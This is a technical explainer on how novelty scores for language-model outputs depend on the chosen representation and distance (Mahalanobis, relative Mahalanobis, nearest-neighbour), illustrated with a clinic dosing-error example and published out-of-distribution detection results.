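# Which internal representation defines novelty when language-model outputs are scored for review

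## What is a novelty score, and why does it depend on a representation?

A novelty score measures how far a language model's output lies from a set of outputs that people have already seen. A team with little time for checking can send the highest-scoring, least familiar outputs to its experts first. The score is computed by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers, so some procedure must first turn each text into a vector. That vector, together with the space it lies in, is the text's representation (many authors write "embedding"). Using a different model to produce the vectors can change which of two outputs the experts review first.

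### The review problem

Language models produce text faster than experts can check it. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) describes a case from philology in which three models translated 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Very few people can check these translations. A fluent translation may still drop a doctrinally important phrase or reverse who acts on whom, so skimming does not reliably catch such errors.

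A clinic might have 10,000 answers from a medical chatbot and one pharmacist with time to read 100 of them. If five of the answers contain a mistake new to the clinic, a random sample of 100 will miss all five about 95% of the time. The pharmacist will mostly reread mistakes already on file. A novelty score is meant to improve on random sampling by putting answers unlike those on file first.

An item can be unfamiliar without being wrong. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether an item comes from the same distribution as earlier data from whether models will handle it accurately. Metzger's results fit this distinction. Passages with rarer and less formulaic Pali went wrong more often, but scoring only the rarity of the source text missed many errors in particular translations.

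### The three choices behind a score

Park and colleagues also observe that methods for detecting novelty with a trained model mostly share one form. They start from a set of distances:

D(x) = { dist(h(x), h(r)) for every r in R }

Here x is the new output, h is the function that turns text into a vector, R is the reference set (the outputs that count as already seen) and dist is a distance between two vectors. A final rule reduces the distances to one number, for instance by keeping the smallest or averaging the k smallest. Some methods instead summarise R by its mean and spread, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Both approaches require choosing a representation, a reference set and a distance.

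Published scores differ in these choices, most of all in the reference set. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines novelty as the smallest cosine distance between a generated text and any document in the model's whole pretraining corpus. Searching the corpora of two small open model families required about 20 terabytes of embeddings and indices. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) uses a far smaller reference set, containing only the base model's responses to the same prompt. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) uses no outside reference set and compares a group of the model's own responses with one another. A response that repeats a web page almost word for word would score near zero against a pretraining corpus that contains the page, but it could score high against the base model's responses if the base model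 never wrote anything like it.

Smaller decisions also affect the score. *One Model, Many Modes* encodes the response without its prompt, cuts it off after 8,192 tokens and gives an empty response a novelty of zero. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* rescales the scores within a group to run from 0 to 1, so the most unusual of several near-identical responses can still score close to 1.

The representation h is computed first and limits what the distance formula and reference set can distinguish. If h gives two texts the same vector, the distance between them is zero under any formula, and a larger reference set does not recover the difference.

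The representation need not come from a neural network. Metzger's novelty index counts rare words and rare character sequences in the Pali source, then subtracts for stock formulas and for close neighbours in the corpus. But Davydov and colleagues point out that, as texts get longer, the overlap in exact word sequences between a text and its paraphrase shrinks to nothing, so the paraphrase looks entirely new. That is one reason to use vectors from trained models, in the hope that they reflect meaning.

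### From tokens to one vector

A language model reads text as tokens, each about the size of a word or part of a word. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state or activation. A 200-token answer in a model with 30 layers therefore has 6,000 hidden states. Most novelty scores need a single vector for the whole answer, and pooling is the step that reduces the hidden states to that vector.

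Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, pool the final layer's hidden states g₁ to g_T, one for each of the T output tokens, by computing their average, (g₁ + … + g_T) / T. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, prefers an encoder that keeps only the last token's state, because an average may dilute a small factual change. But *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) notes that in an ordinary language model, training shapes the last state to predict the next token, not to summarise a sentence. It also cites results on 32 embedding tasks where layers from the middle of the network often beat the final one. Specifying a representation therefore requires naming the layer and the pooling rule as well as the model.

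Two distances recur. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences coordinate by coordinate, add them up and take the root. Cosine similarity depends only on direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle, and cosine distance is 1 minus this value. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart in Euclidean distance and 0 apart in cosine distance. Scaling all vectors to length 1 makes both distances rank neighbours the same way, because the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance.

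The vectors come mainly from four kinds of model. A sentence encoder is a general-purpose model trained to pull similar texts together and push dissimilar ones apart, as *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) describes. A fine-tuned classifier is trained further on labelled examples of the task, such as answers that pharmacists marked safe or unsafe, and its hidden states serve to separate those labels. A reward model learns from human preferences to score outputs, and its hidden states are intermediate steps in computing that score. The policy, meaning the language model whose outputs are under review, already computed hidden states while writing, so using them takes almost no extra computation. Each kind of model is trained to make different distinctions between texts, so there is no particular reason to expect the same outputs to lie far away in all four.

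### A worked example: the dosing answers

Suppose the answers on file at the clinic all confuse milligrams with grams, and all have the even tone of a patient leaflet. Two new answers arrive. Answer B also confuses milligrams with grams, but its wording is casual. Answer C keeps the leaflet tone and has the units right, but it recommends the full dose of a drug to a patient whose kidneys can barely clear it. No answer on file ignores kidney function.

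Place the answers on two axes, wording and content. The mean of the reference set sits at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 3). An encoder may stretch or shrink either axis. Call the factor for wording a and the factor for content b, so that

distance from the mean = √((a × wording)² + (b × content)²)

The distance is Euclidean because the mean sits at the origin, which has no direction and hence no cosine.

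| Encoder | Distance of B | Distance of C | Looks newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both axes at full size (a = 1, b = 1) | 4 | 3 | B |
| Content axis shrunk to 0.2 (a = 1, b = 0.2) | 4 | 0.6 | B |
| Wording axis shrunk to 0.2 (a = 0.2, b = 1) | 0.8 | 3 | C |

The answers, the reference set and the distance formula stay the same, and only the encoder changes. C scores higher than B when 3b > 4a, that is, when the weight on content is more than a third larger than the weight on wording.

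The clinic could also change the reference set. Suppose it adds one casually worded milligram answer close to B and scores new answers by their distance to the nearest reference answer. B's score then drops to almost zero under any of the three encoders. C's score does not rise, and C still lies close to the leaflet-style answers where the encoder has shrunk the content axis.

Real encoders do not have labelled axes, so one has to test how much wording counts relative to content. The 24 encoders that Opitz and Michail tested have between 384 and 4,096 coordinates each. Their results should worry the clinic, because the similarity between written measurements followed the characters used to write them more closely than the quantities they expressed.

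### Surface form and error kind

A pharmacist looking for new kinds of mistake wants C first, because reading B means spending time on a problem already on file. A colleague who audits changes in tone, perhaps after an update that made the chatbot friendlier, may well want B first, so each would consider the other's ranking a bad one.

Surface form is an answer's wording, tone, layout, length and language, as opposed to what it claims or does. An error kind is a class of mistakes that a reviewer would consider the same however they are worded. B has a new surface form but an old error kind, and C is the reverse.

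Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of telling data that resemble a reference set from data that do not, makes a similar distinction. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates background shift from semantic shift. Going from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because the words of praise stay the same while "movie" changes to "book". A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant is a semantic shift, because the request belongs to a class absent from training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) draws a similar line between covariate shift and semantic shift. The field also calls data near-OOD when they differ slightly from the reference set and far-OOD when they differ greatly. For a summarising model that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on BBC news, articles from other publishers were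 near-OOD and casual dialogues were far-OOD.

The 2021 paper formally defines background features as those whose distribution is the same for every label, and semantic features as those whose distribution varies with the label. Which features count as background therefore depends on the purpose of the labels. B's casual wording is background if the labels record the kind of error, but semantic if they record tone.

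Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new item scores above a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text, with the confidence of a classifier. When film reviews were the familiar data and Yelp business reviews were the new data, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.987 and classifier confidence only 0.575. On news categories that the classifier had never seen, confidence did better, at 0.789 against 0.602 for perplexity. This pattern closely resembles that of B and C, although neither detector measures a distance between vectors.

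AUROC can't determine which kind of novelty matters, because someone has to label the new items beforehand. If we label answers like C new and answers like B familiar, the encoder with the shrunken content axis gets 0 and the one with the shrunken wording axis gets 1; swapping the labels reverses these results.

### Why a richer representation does not settle it

*No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that a representation can be rich enough to make both B and C stand out. In its toy model, normal items scatter around a mean in d independent dimensions, with variance 1 in each, and an anomaly differs only by a shift of size Δ along one dimension. A normal item's squared distance from the mean is about d, give or take √(2d), and the shift adds Δ² on average.

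C's shift of 3 adds 9 to its squared distance on average. In two dimensions, normal items' squared distances have a standard deviation of 2, so C is easy to spot. In 200 dimensions, the standard deviation is 20, so C is hard to distinguish from normal items. For large d, the gap between the detector's true and false positive rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

They saw a similar pattern in a small set of diabetes records. A nearest-neighbour detector that used only healthy patients for reference improved as they added the four most relevant attributes, then got worse with each of the other four. Their remaining tests use images, and the dimensions of a text encoder are neither independent nor equal in spread, so the results suggest a risk for text but don't measure it. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, concludes that no single representation fits all anomaly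 detection tasks.

A team therefore has to decide which differences it cares about before it picks an encoder. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) criticize papers for calling datasets "diverse" without specifying whether they vary in style or meaning. The word "novel" can be vague in the same way.

Even a clear decision may be hard to act on. Reiss and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier trained on labelled anomalies detected anomalies better than nearest-neighbour distance did on the same vectors, because it could learn which attributes mattered. But the pharmacist has no labelled examples of an error that nobody at the clinic has seen yet, so she can't train a classifier to detect it.

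## How do Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances turn vectors into scores?

The pharmacist has no labelled examples of unseen errors, but an encoder can turn each answer she has on file into a vector. She then needs a rule for scoring a new answer's vector against those on file. The common rules differ in how much of the file they keep. Mahalanobis distance keeps only the average vector and the spread around it. Relative Mahalanobis distance also uses the average and spread of a broad background collection. Nearest-neighbour distance keeps every vector on file.

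### Mahalanobis distance

In one dimension, Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary count of standard deviations. If the values on file average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 16 lies 3 standard deviations out. With d coordinates, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the n reference vectors r₁ to rₙ to get the mean μ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S, the average of (rᵢ − μ)(rᵢ − μ)ᵀ over all reference vectors. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
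3. Invert S.
4. Score a new vector z by MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ).

This is the squared distance, which papers on OOD detection usually use directly because taking the square root does not change the ranking. The dosing example below takes the square root so that its numbers can be compared with the earlier ones.

The formula is easier to read after a rotation. Every covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the reference vectors vary without correlation. If λⱼ is their variance along direction j, and lⱼ is the new vector's offset from the mean along that direction, then

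MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

An offset therefore counts for more in directions where the reference set varies little. Suppose the clinic's answers have a standard deviation of 1 in both wording and content. Answer B (old error, casual wording) then scores 4, and answer C (new error, leaflet wording) scores 3. If the file had mixed leaflet answers with chattier ones, so that wording had a standard deviation of 4 around the same mean, B would score 1 and C would still score 3, even with the same encoder.

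The mean and covariance fully describe a set of vectors only if the set is Gaussian (a single bell-shaped cloud). In that case, MD(z) equals −2 times the log of the probability density at z, plus a constant, so less probable vectors get higher scores. When the vectors have class labels, researchers often fit one mean per class and use the smallest distance as the score.

### Linear changes to the encoder cancel out

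Suppose a second encoder gives every text the vector z′ = Az + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. A may stretch, shrink, rotate or shear the space, as long as another matrix can undo the change. The new mean is Aμ + c, so the new offset is A(z − μ). The new covariance is the average of A(rᵢ − μ)(rᵢ − μ)ᵀAᵀ, which equals ASAᵀ, and its inverse is (Aᵀ)⁻¹S⁻¹A⁻¹. Putting these into the formula gives

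MD′(z′) = (z − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ S⁻¹ A⁻¹ A (z − μ) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) = MD(z)

So Mahalanobis distance is the same under both encoders.

In the clinic's dosing example, dividing by the spread makes all three encoders agree, with a score of 4 for B and 3 for C. The encoder that shrinks content to a fifth moves C from 3 to 0.6, but it also shrinks the content spread of the answers on file from 1 to 0.2, and 0.6/0.2 is 3 again.

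By contrast, Euclidean distance changes when an axis is rescaled, as the earlier table showed, and so does cosine similarity. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but shrinking the second axis to a fifth of its scale raises it to 0.98. Nearest-neighbour scores have the same problem because they use one of these two measures.

The encoder can still matter under Mahalanobis distance. The proof that it does not requires an invertible linear map between the two encoders and an exact inverse of the covariance. These conditions can fail in several ways.

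No distance formula can recover information that an encoder has discarded. Very strong shrinkage can have the same effect in practice, because computers store coordinates with limited precision and rounding erases what is left.

Two encoders can also differ non-linearly, as when one scales every vector to length 1 and so divides each by a different number. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined the effect of this scaling on image classifiers. If a classifier's vectors were Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, those within a class would have nearly equal lengths. In one strong classifier, SwinV2-B, the lengths varied widely, and long vectors got high scores whether the image was familiar or new. Many new images had short vectors and passed as familiar. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, 58.2% of new ones also passed, compared with 31.3% for a slightly less accurate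 classifier whose vector lengths roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting the Gaussian improved detection consistently across 44 image models.

The third exception is regularisation, which is common because S is hard to estimate.

### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for d = 1,024 has d(d + 1)/2 = 524,800 distinct entries, and a file of a few hundred answers cannot determine them. With n reference vectors, the offsets from the mean span at most n − 1 dimensions. If n is no larger than d, some direction has zero variance in the sample, so S has no inverse. A clinic with 300 answers would have this problem even with a small encoder of 384 coordinates.

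Having only a few more vectors than coordinates is also not enough. For Gaussian data with d coordinates, the n reference answers used to estimate the mean and covariance score exactly d on average, while new familiar answers average about d × n/(n − d). At d = 1,024 and n = 2,000, the averages are 1,024 for the reference answers and about 2,100 for the new ones. A team that set its threshold using the reference answers would flag nearly every new answer, so it should set the threshold using familiar answers left out of the estimate. With 10,000 reference answers, the average for new familiar answers falls to about 1,140.

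The usual repair is to add a small constant ε to every diagonal entry of S before inverting it. The elliptical bonus, an exploration reward from reinforcement learning, uses much the same quadratic form with such a constant built in. The constant makes the inverse exist and stops tiny variances from producing huge scores. But ε has a fixed size while the variances depend on the encoder's scale, so the invariance is lost. This is the dosing example again with ε = 0.1:

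| Encoder | Euclidean: B, C | Mahalanobis: B, C | Mahalanobis with ε = 0.1: B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both axes at full size | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 3.81, 2.86 |
| Content axis shrunk to 0.2 | 4, 0.6 | 4, 3 | 3.81, 1.60 |
| Wording axis shrunk to 0.2 | 0.8, 3 | 4, 3 | 2.14, 2.86 |

In the last row, the constant is enough to put C ahead of B. A direction that the encoder has shrunk well below √ε barely affects the score. With a larger ε, the scores approach ordinary Euclidean distance up to a common factor, and the ranking again depends on the encoder's scale. Two teams that both report "Mahalanobis distance" may therefore be computing quite different things, and readers can't tell unless both teams also report ε and the size of the reference set.

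### What many dimensions do to the score

Mahalanobis distance achieves its invariance by rescaling every direction to unit spread. The drawback is that a direction in which the reference answers barely differ adds as much random variation to the score as the most informative direction.

For Gaussian data with a known mean and covariance, this rescaling reproduces the toy model of Reiss and colleagues. Familiar answers' scores average d with a standard deviation of √(2d), because each score is the sum of d squared terms with mean 1 and variance 2. At d = 1,024, that standard deviation is about 45. A shift of s standard deviations along one direction adds s² to the score on average, so s must be about 6.7 to raise the score by 45.

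C's shift of 3 adds only 9. Under a normal approximation, the AUROC for telling answers like C from familiar ones is about 0.56, barely above chance. A shift of 6.7 raises it only to about 0.76. The kidney error would have to change many coordinates at once, or one by a very large amount, for this score to reliably flag it for the pharmacist.

One could compute the Mahalanobis distance along only some of the directions. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, on photographs from the similar CIFAR-10. The new images stood out along the 120 directions of largest variance but looked like familiar images along the rest. Because the score sums over all directions, the uninformative ones obscured the difference, and the AUROC was 0.75.

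Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that whether dropping the low-variance directions helps depends on the model. Some image models reached nearly their best detection with a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions. For one vision transformer, the best detection came mainly from the directions of smallest variance. A team with no examples of the novelty it is looking for can't tell in advance which case applies to its model.

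### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance deals with the uninformative directions by subtraction. Besides the reference set's μ and S, it needs the mean μ₀ and covariance S₀ of a background set, computed with the same encoder:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z), where MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

A positive score means that z lies further from the reference set than from the background, with each distance scaled by that set's covariance. Both terms are Mahalanobis distances, so the invariance proof also applies to their difference. Under the Gaussian assumption, RMD is, up to a constant, twice the log of the ratio of background density to reference density.

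Along a single direction where the reference and background sets have the same mean and have variances λ and λ₀ respectively, an offset l from that mean contributes l²(1/λ − 1/λ₀) to the relative Mahalanobis score. If the variances are equal, the contribution is zero, so the direction adds no noise.

In 2021 Ren and colleagues tested this idea on simulated Gaussian data in which familiar and new items differed along only one direction. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83, and the relative version had 1. On the CIFAR images, the relative version raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. They also tested how well the distances detected user requests outside a set of known intents. With vectors from the language model BERT, before fine-tuning for the task, the relative version raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After fine-tuning, both distances scored about 0.98. The researchers conjecture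 that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

In these experiments the background was the whole training set with its labels ignored. A file of chatbot answers has no such labels, so the background must come from elsewhere, and the choice affects which answers look new. Suppose the clinic uses general health writing from the web as its background. This writing has the same mean as the clinic's file, with a standard deviation of 4 in wording and 1 in content. In squared units, B scores 16 − 1 = 15 and C scores 9 − 9 = 0. If the background's standard deviation in content were 3, C would score 9 − 1 = 8.

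Relative distance therefore gives high scores to answers that differ from the reference set in directions where the background varies widely. Casual wording is a good example, because it is common on the web. A dosing error that is as unusual on the web as in the clinic's file adds little or nothing to the score, which is arguably the wrong result for the pharmacist, who would want to see that error first. Relative distance suits teams who want to know whether outputs have drifted from their own domain towards ordinary text.

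### Nearest-neighbour distance

Nearest-neighbour scoring drops the Gaussian. The method of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, works as follows:

1. Scale every reference vector to length 1 and store it.
2. Scale the new vector to length 1.
3. Compute its Euclidean distance to each stored vector.
4. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest as the score.

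To turn the score into a decision, they set a threshold that about 95% of familiar items pass. Setting it requires no novel examples.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 lowered the share of new images that passed as familiar by about 61 percentage points on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Without scaling, the distances between familiar images were large too, because familiar images tended to have longer vectors than new ones.

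The value of k sets how many similar answers must be on file before a new one looks familiar. With k = 1, a single earlier answer makes its near-copies look familiar, while with k = 5 the first few repeats of an error still look new, because the fifth-nearest answer on file is something else. A pharmacist who wants to see each kind of mistake once would choose a small k, but a single stray answer on file could then make a whole region of the space look familiar. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet images, they cut k to 10 and detection hardly changed. Averaging the k nearest distances worked about as well as using the k-th alone.

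They also used a standard test to check whether the vectors within each class were Gaussian, and rejected that hypothesis. On ImageNet, with the same ResNet-50 classifier, nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.95 and Mahalanobis distance 0.87. Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the five CIFAR-10 sets of new images, with 0.98 against 0.95 on photographs of house numbers and 0.99 against 0.96 on iSUN.

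Nearest-neighbour scoring doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix or inverting it, a step that Sun and colleagues point out can be numerically unstable. But it assumes that the encoder's own scale is right. It doesn't rescale directions in which wording varies a lot and content varies little, so the encoder's relative weighting of wording and content directly affects the score.

### When the reference set has several clusters

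A single Gaussian does worst on a reference set made of separate groups. Suppose half the clinic's answers cluster around −5 on some axis and half around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26. An answer at 0, where the clinic has no answers, gets a Mahalanobis score of 0, the lowest possible, while an answer in the middle of either cluster scores 25/26, or about 0.96. The unfamiliar answer is therefore ranked as more familiar than typical ones. Nearest-neighbour distance handles this case correctly because the stored answer nearest to 0 is typically several units away.

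In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue that text generators produce such data. They projected the encoder states of translation models onto two dimensions and found several clusters, with the Mahalanobis mean plotted among them. In classification, fitting one Gaussian per class avoids the problem, but a translation model has no classes.

Their alternative, Rainproof, uses next-token probabilities instead of hidden states. These are the probabilities a language model assigns to every token in its vocabulary at each step of writing. Rainproof averages them over the whole output and finds the reference text with the closest average, using the Rényi divergence to measure the difference between the two distributions. This is nearest-neighbour scoring with k = 1. A simpler version needs no reference set and measures how far the probabilities at each step are from uniform.

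| New data | Mahalanobis distance | Rainproof with reference set | Rainproof without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Other subject domains | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Other kinds of dialogue | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

These AUROCs support the argument only in part. Mahalanobis distance is clearly worse on changes of subject, but it beats the reference-based Rainproof on changes of language. Darrin and colleagues also tried to detect German inputs to BLOOMZ, a multilingual instruction-following model whose developers had not specifically trained it on German. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.66 and the reference-based Rainproof 0.71, so neither worked well. Rainproof uses different vectors as well as a different distance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lower Mahalanobis scores come from the clumps or from hidden states being less informative than output probabilities.

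### The three distances on summaries and translations

A 2022 study by Ren and colleagues compares scoring methods on the same text vectors. This is now a historical result, from models much smaller than current ones and built differently, with an encoder for the input and a separate decoder for the output. For summarisation, they fine-tuned PEGASUS on BBC news. They averaged the encoder's final-layer states into an input vector and used the averaged decoder states described earlier as the output vector.

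They fitted each reference Gaussian to 10,000 BBC examples, using human-written summaries on the output side. Each background Gaussian came from 10,000 documents of C4, a large collection of web pages, with the model's own summaries of those pages on the output side. The question was whether articles from elsewhere would score higher than unseen BBC articles. They also tried nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1,000, and a logistic regression trained to tell BBC vectors from C4 vectors. The table gives AUROCs:

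| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, nearest neighbour | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input, logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
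| Output, perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Output, nearest neighbour | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output, logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, switching from plain to relative Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC of the input vectors from 0.651 to 0.828. Keeping plain Mahalanobis distance but switching from input to output vectors raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.944, so the representation mattered more than the distance here. The study suggests this may be because bad summaries look very unlike the reference summaries. For some CNN articles, for example, the model simply wrote that all images are copyrighted.

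Perplexity did worse than chance on the same articles, because the model assigned lower perplexity to its own summaries of CNN stories than to its summaries of BBC stories.

The nearest-neighbour rows may understate that method's performance. Ren and colleagues took k = 1,000 from the ImageNet experiments, where the reference set held over a million images. If their reference set was the same 10,000 BBC examples, each score was the distance to the 1,000th-nearest vector, a tenth of the way through the set. Sun and colleagues used k = 10 with an image sample of about that size. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the recommended value may not have been the best for text.

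A CNN article differs from a BBC article in house style, layout and vocabulary as well as in the events it reports, and any of these differences could produce a high AUROC. The data sets that were easiest to detect also shared the fewest words and phrases with the BBC articles. The clinic therefore can't tell from these figures whether the vectors would separate a new kind of mistake from an old mistake in new wording.

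The translation experiments are more relevant to that question. The team trained an English-to-French model on data from a 2015 translation contest and fitted each Gaussian to 100,000 sentences. Relative Mahalanobis distance on the input vectors detected passages from the Koran with an AUROC of 0.957 and film subtitles with 0.969. On legal text its AUROC was 0.389, so legal sentences were usually scored as more familiar than held-out sentences from the training domain. The highest AUROC any method reached on legal text was only 0.511, from plain Mahalanobis distance on the input vectors. Changing the background from ParaCrawl, a web collection of translated sentences, to sentences from C4 lowered the AUROC of relative distance to 0.269.

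Ren and colleagues suggest overlap in wording as one possible cause. In the legal test set, 48.8% of the distinct words also occurred in the training data, a higher share than in any other test set, including the held-out sentences. The four sets with the least overlap in words and short phrases (Reddit comments, the Koran, subtitles and IT manuals) also had the four highest AUROCs for relative distance on input vectors. This is consistent with the vectors responding largely to vocabulary, but nine test sets can't establish that, and sets with unusual words tend to have unusual subjects too. The model also translated legal text better than any other set by an automatic quality measure, so "familiar" may have been a fair description of that text.

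### Logistic regression as an alternative

The logistic regression in the table is closely related to relative Mahalanobis distance. If the reference and background sets are both Gaussian and equally large, the log-odds that a vector belongs to the background equal half its relative Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. If the two sets also share one covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel and the log-odds become a weighted sum of the coordinates, which is the form logistic regression fits. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses a separate covariance estimate for each set, so it keeps the squared terms.

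This classifier was the best detector on CNN/Daily Mail, and it needs no labelled errors, only background text. But its weighted sum of coordinates measures position along the single line that best separates the reference set from the background. An answer can move any distance at right angles to that line without its score changing. The classifier would detect the kidney error only if the error happened to move an answer towards ordinary web text. It was also poor at distinguishing degrees of novelty. Its scores for other news publishers and for chat dialogues largely overlapped, whereas relative Mahalanobis distance placed the news between the BBC articles and the dialogues.

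### Results on newer image models

Two recent comparisons use image models, so their numbers don't apply to text, but they test whether the ranking of the distances is stable. In 2022, nearest-neighbour distance beat Mahalanobis distance by a wide margin on ImageNet. Müller and Hein report that Mahalanobis distance does better than nearest-neighbour distance when they divide each vector by its length before fitting the Gaussian.

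Janiak and colleagues generalise that division by replacing z with z/‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 scales it to length 1. They choose β using only familiar data, based on how many directions the vectors spread into locally and how quickly the variance within a class falls from one direction to the next. On one large vision transformer, this version of Mahalanobis distance misclassified 25.3% of new images as familiar, compared with 34.3% for nearest neighbours. Relative Mahalanobis distance improved on the plain version in most settings, especially for models not fine-tuned on the reference data, much as it had with BERT.

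However, no distance was reliable across models. In a test of twelve image models using nearest-neighbour distance and the same test images, the share of new images mistaken for familiar ones ranged from 30.1% to 50.0%. Models with higher classification accuracy were not reliably better at detecting new images.

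## What does a general-purpose sentence encoder treat as new?

Every distance formula is applied to vectors that have already been computed. For text, these most often come from a general-purpose sentence encoder, which a team can download or rent and use without training a model. The pairs of texts used to train the encoder largely determine which texts it places far apart.

### How training on pairs shapes the vector

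Developers usually train sentence encoders contrastively. They collect pairs of texts that should count as alike, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, and repeat three steps many times:

1. Take a batch of pairs, say 100, and encode all 200 texts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the first text of each pair and the second text of every pair.
3. Adjust the encoder so that each first text moves closer to its own partner and away from the other 99 second texts.

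The quantity to minimise for one text is typically

L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_m/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity to the partner, s₁ to s_m are the similarities to the m other texts, and τ is a small constant called the temperature. L is close to zero when the partner is clearly the most similar text.

The push on each of the other texts is proportional to its term in the denominator. With τ = 0.05, a text at similarity 0.6 gets a push about 22,000 times as strong as one at 0.1. Training therefore pushes almost entirely on texts that the encoder still confuses with the partner.

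Suppose a batch pairs a question about a drug's dose with a correct answer, and the other pairs are about gardening and tax. The drug's name is enough to match the question to its answer, so L can fall almost to zero even if the vector contains nothing about the patient's kidneys. If the batch also included an answer recommending the full dose despite failing kidneys, the encoder would have to represent that error to distinguish the two answers. Developers call such a text a hard negative.

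Differences inside a pair have the opposite effect. Paraphrases differ in wording, so a coordinate that tracks wording lowers s⁺, and training shrinks it. The choice of pairs should therefore have roughly these effects:

| Pairs pulled together | Texts pushed away | Differences kept | Differences lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence and its paraphrase | Sentences on other subjects | Subject and gist | Wording |
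| A question and a page that answers it | Pages on other subjects | Subject | Whether the text asks or answers |
| Two posts by one author | Other authors' posts on the same subject | Style | Subject |

An encoder trained as in the last row would rank answer B (old error, casual wording) well ahead of answer C (new error, leaflet wording). Real encoders lose only part of these differences, as Opitz and Michail found with written measurements.

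Su and colleagues compared encoders built for meaning with one built for style. They assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in a known way, for example in how many topics they covered, and checked whether diversity measures computed from each encoder's vectors ranked the sets correctly. With MiniLM, a small encoder trained on sentence pairs of similar meaning, the best measure had an average Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. With the style encoder, the measures failed to capture the differences in topic among the same sentences.

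### The usual score and its attractions

With a sentence encoder h and a reference set R, the usual novelty score is the cosine distance to the nearest reference text:

N(x) = 1 − max cos(h(x), h(r)), taken over every r in R

The score can run from 0 to 2, but real scores fall in a small part of that range. In *One Model, Many Modes*, the average scores for four ways of prompting one small model ran from 0.155 to 0.205. A threshold chosen for one encoder is therefore unlikely to suit another.

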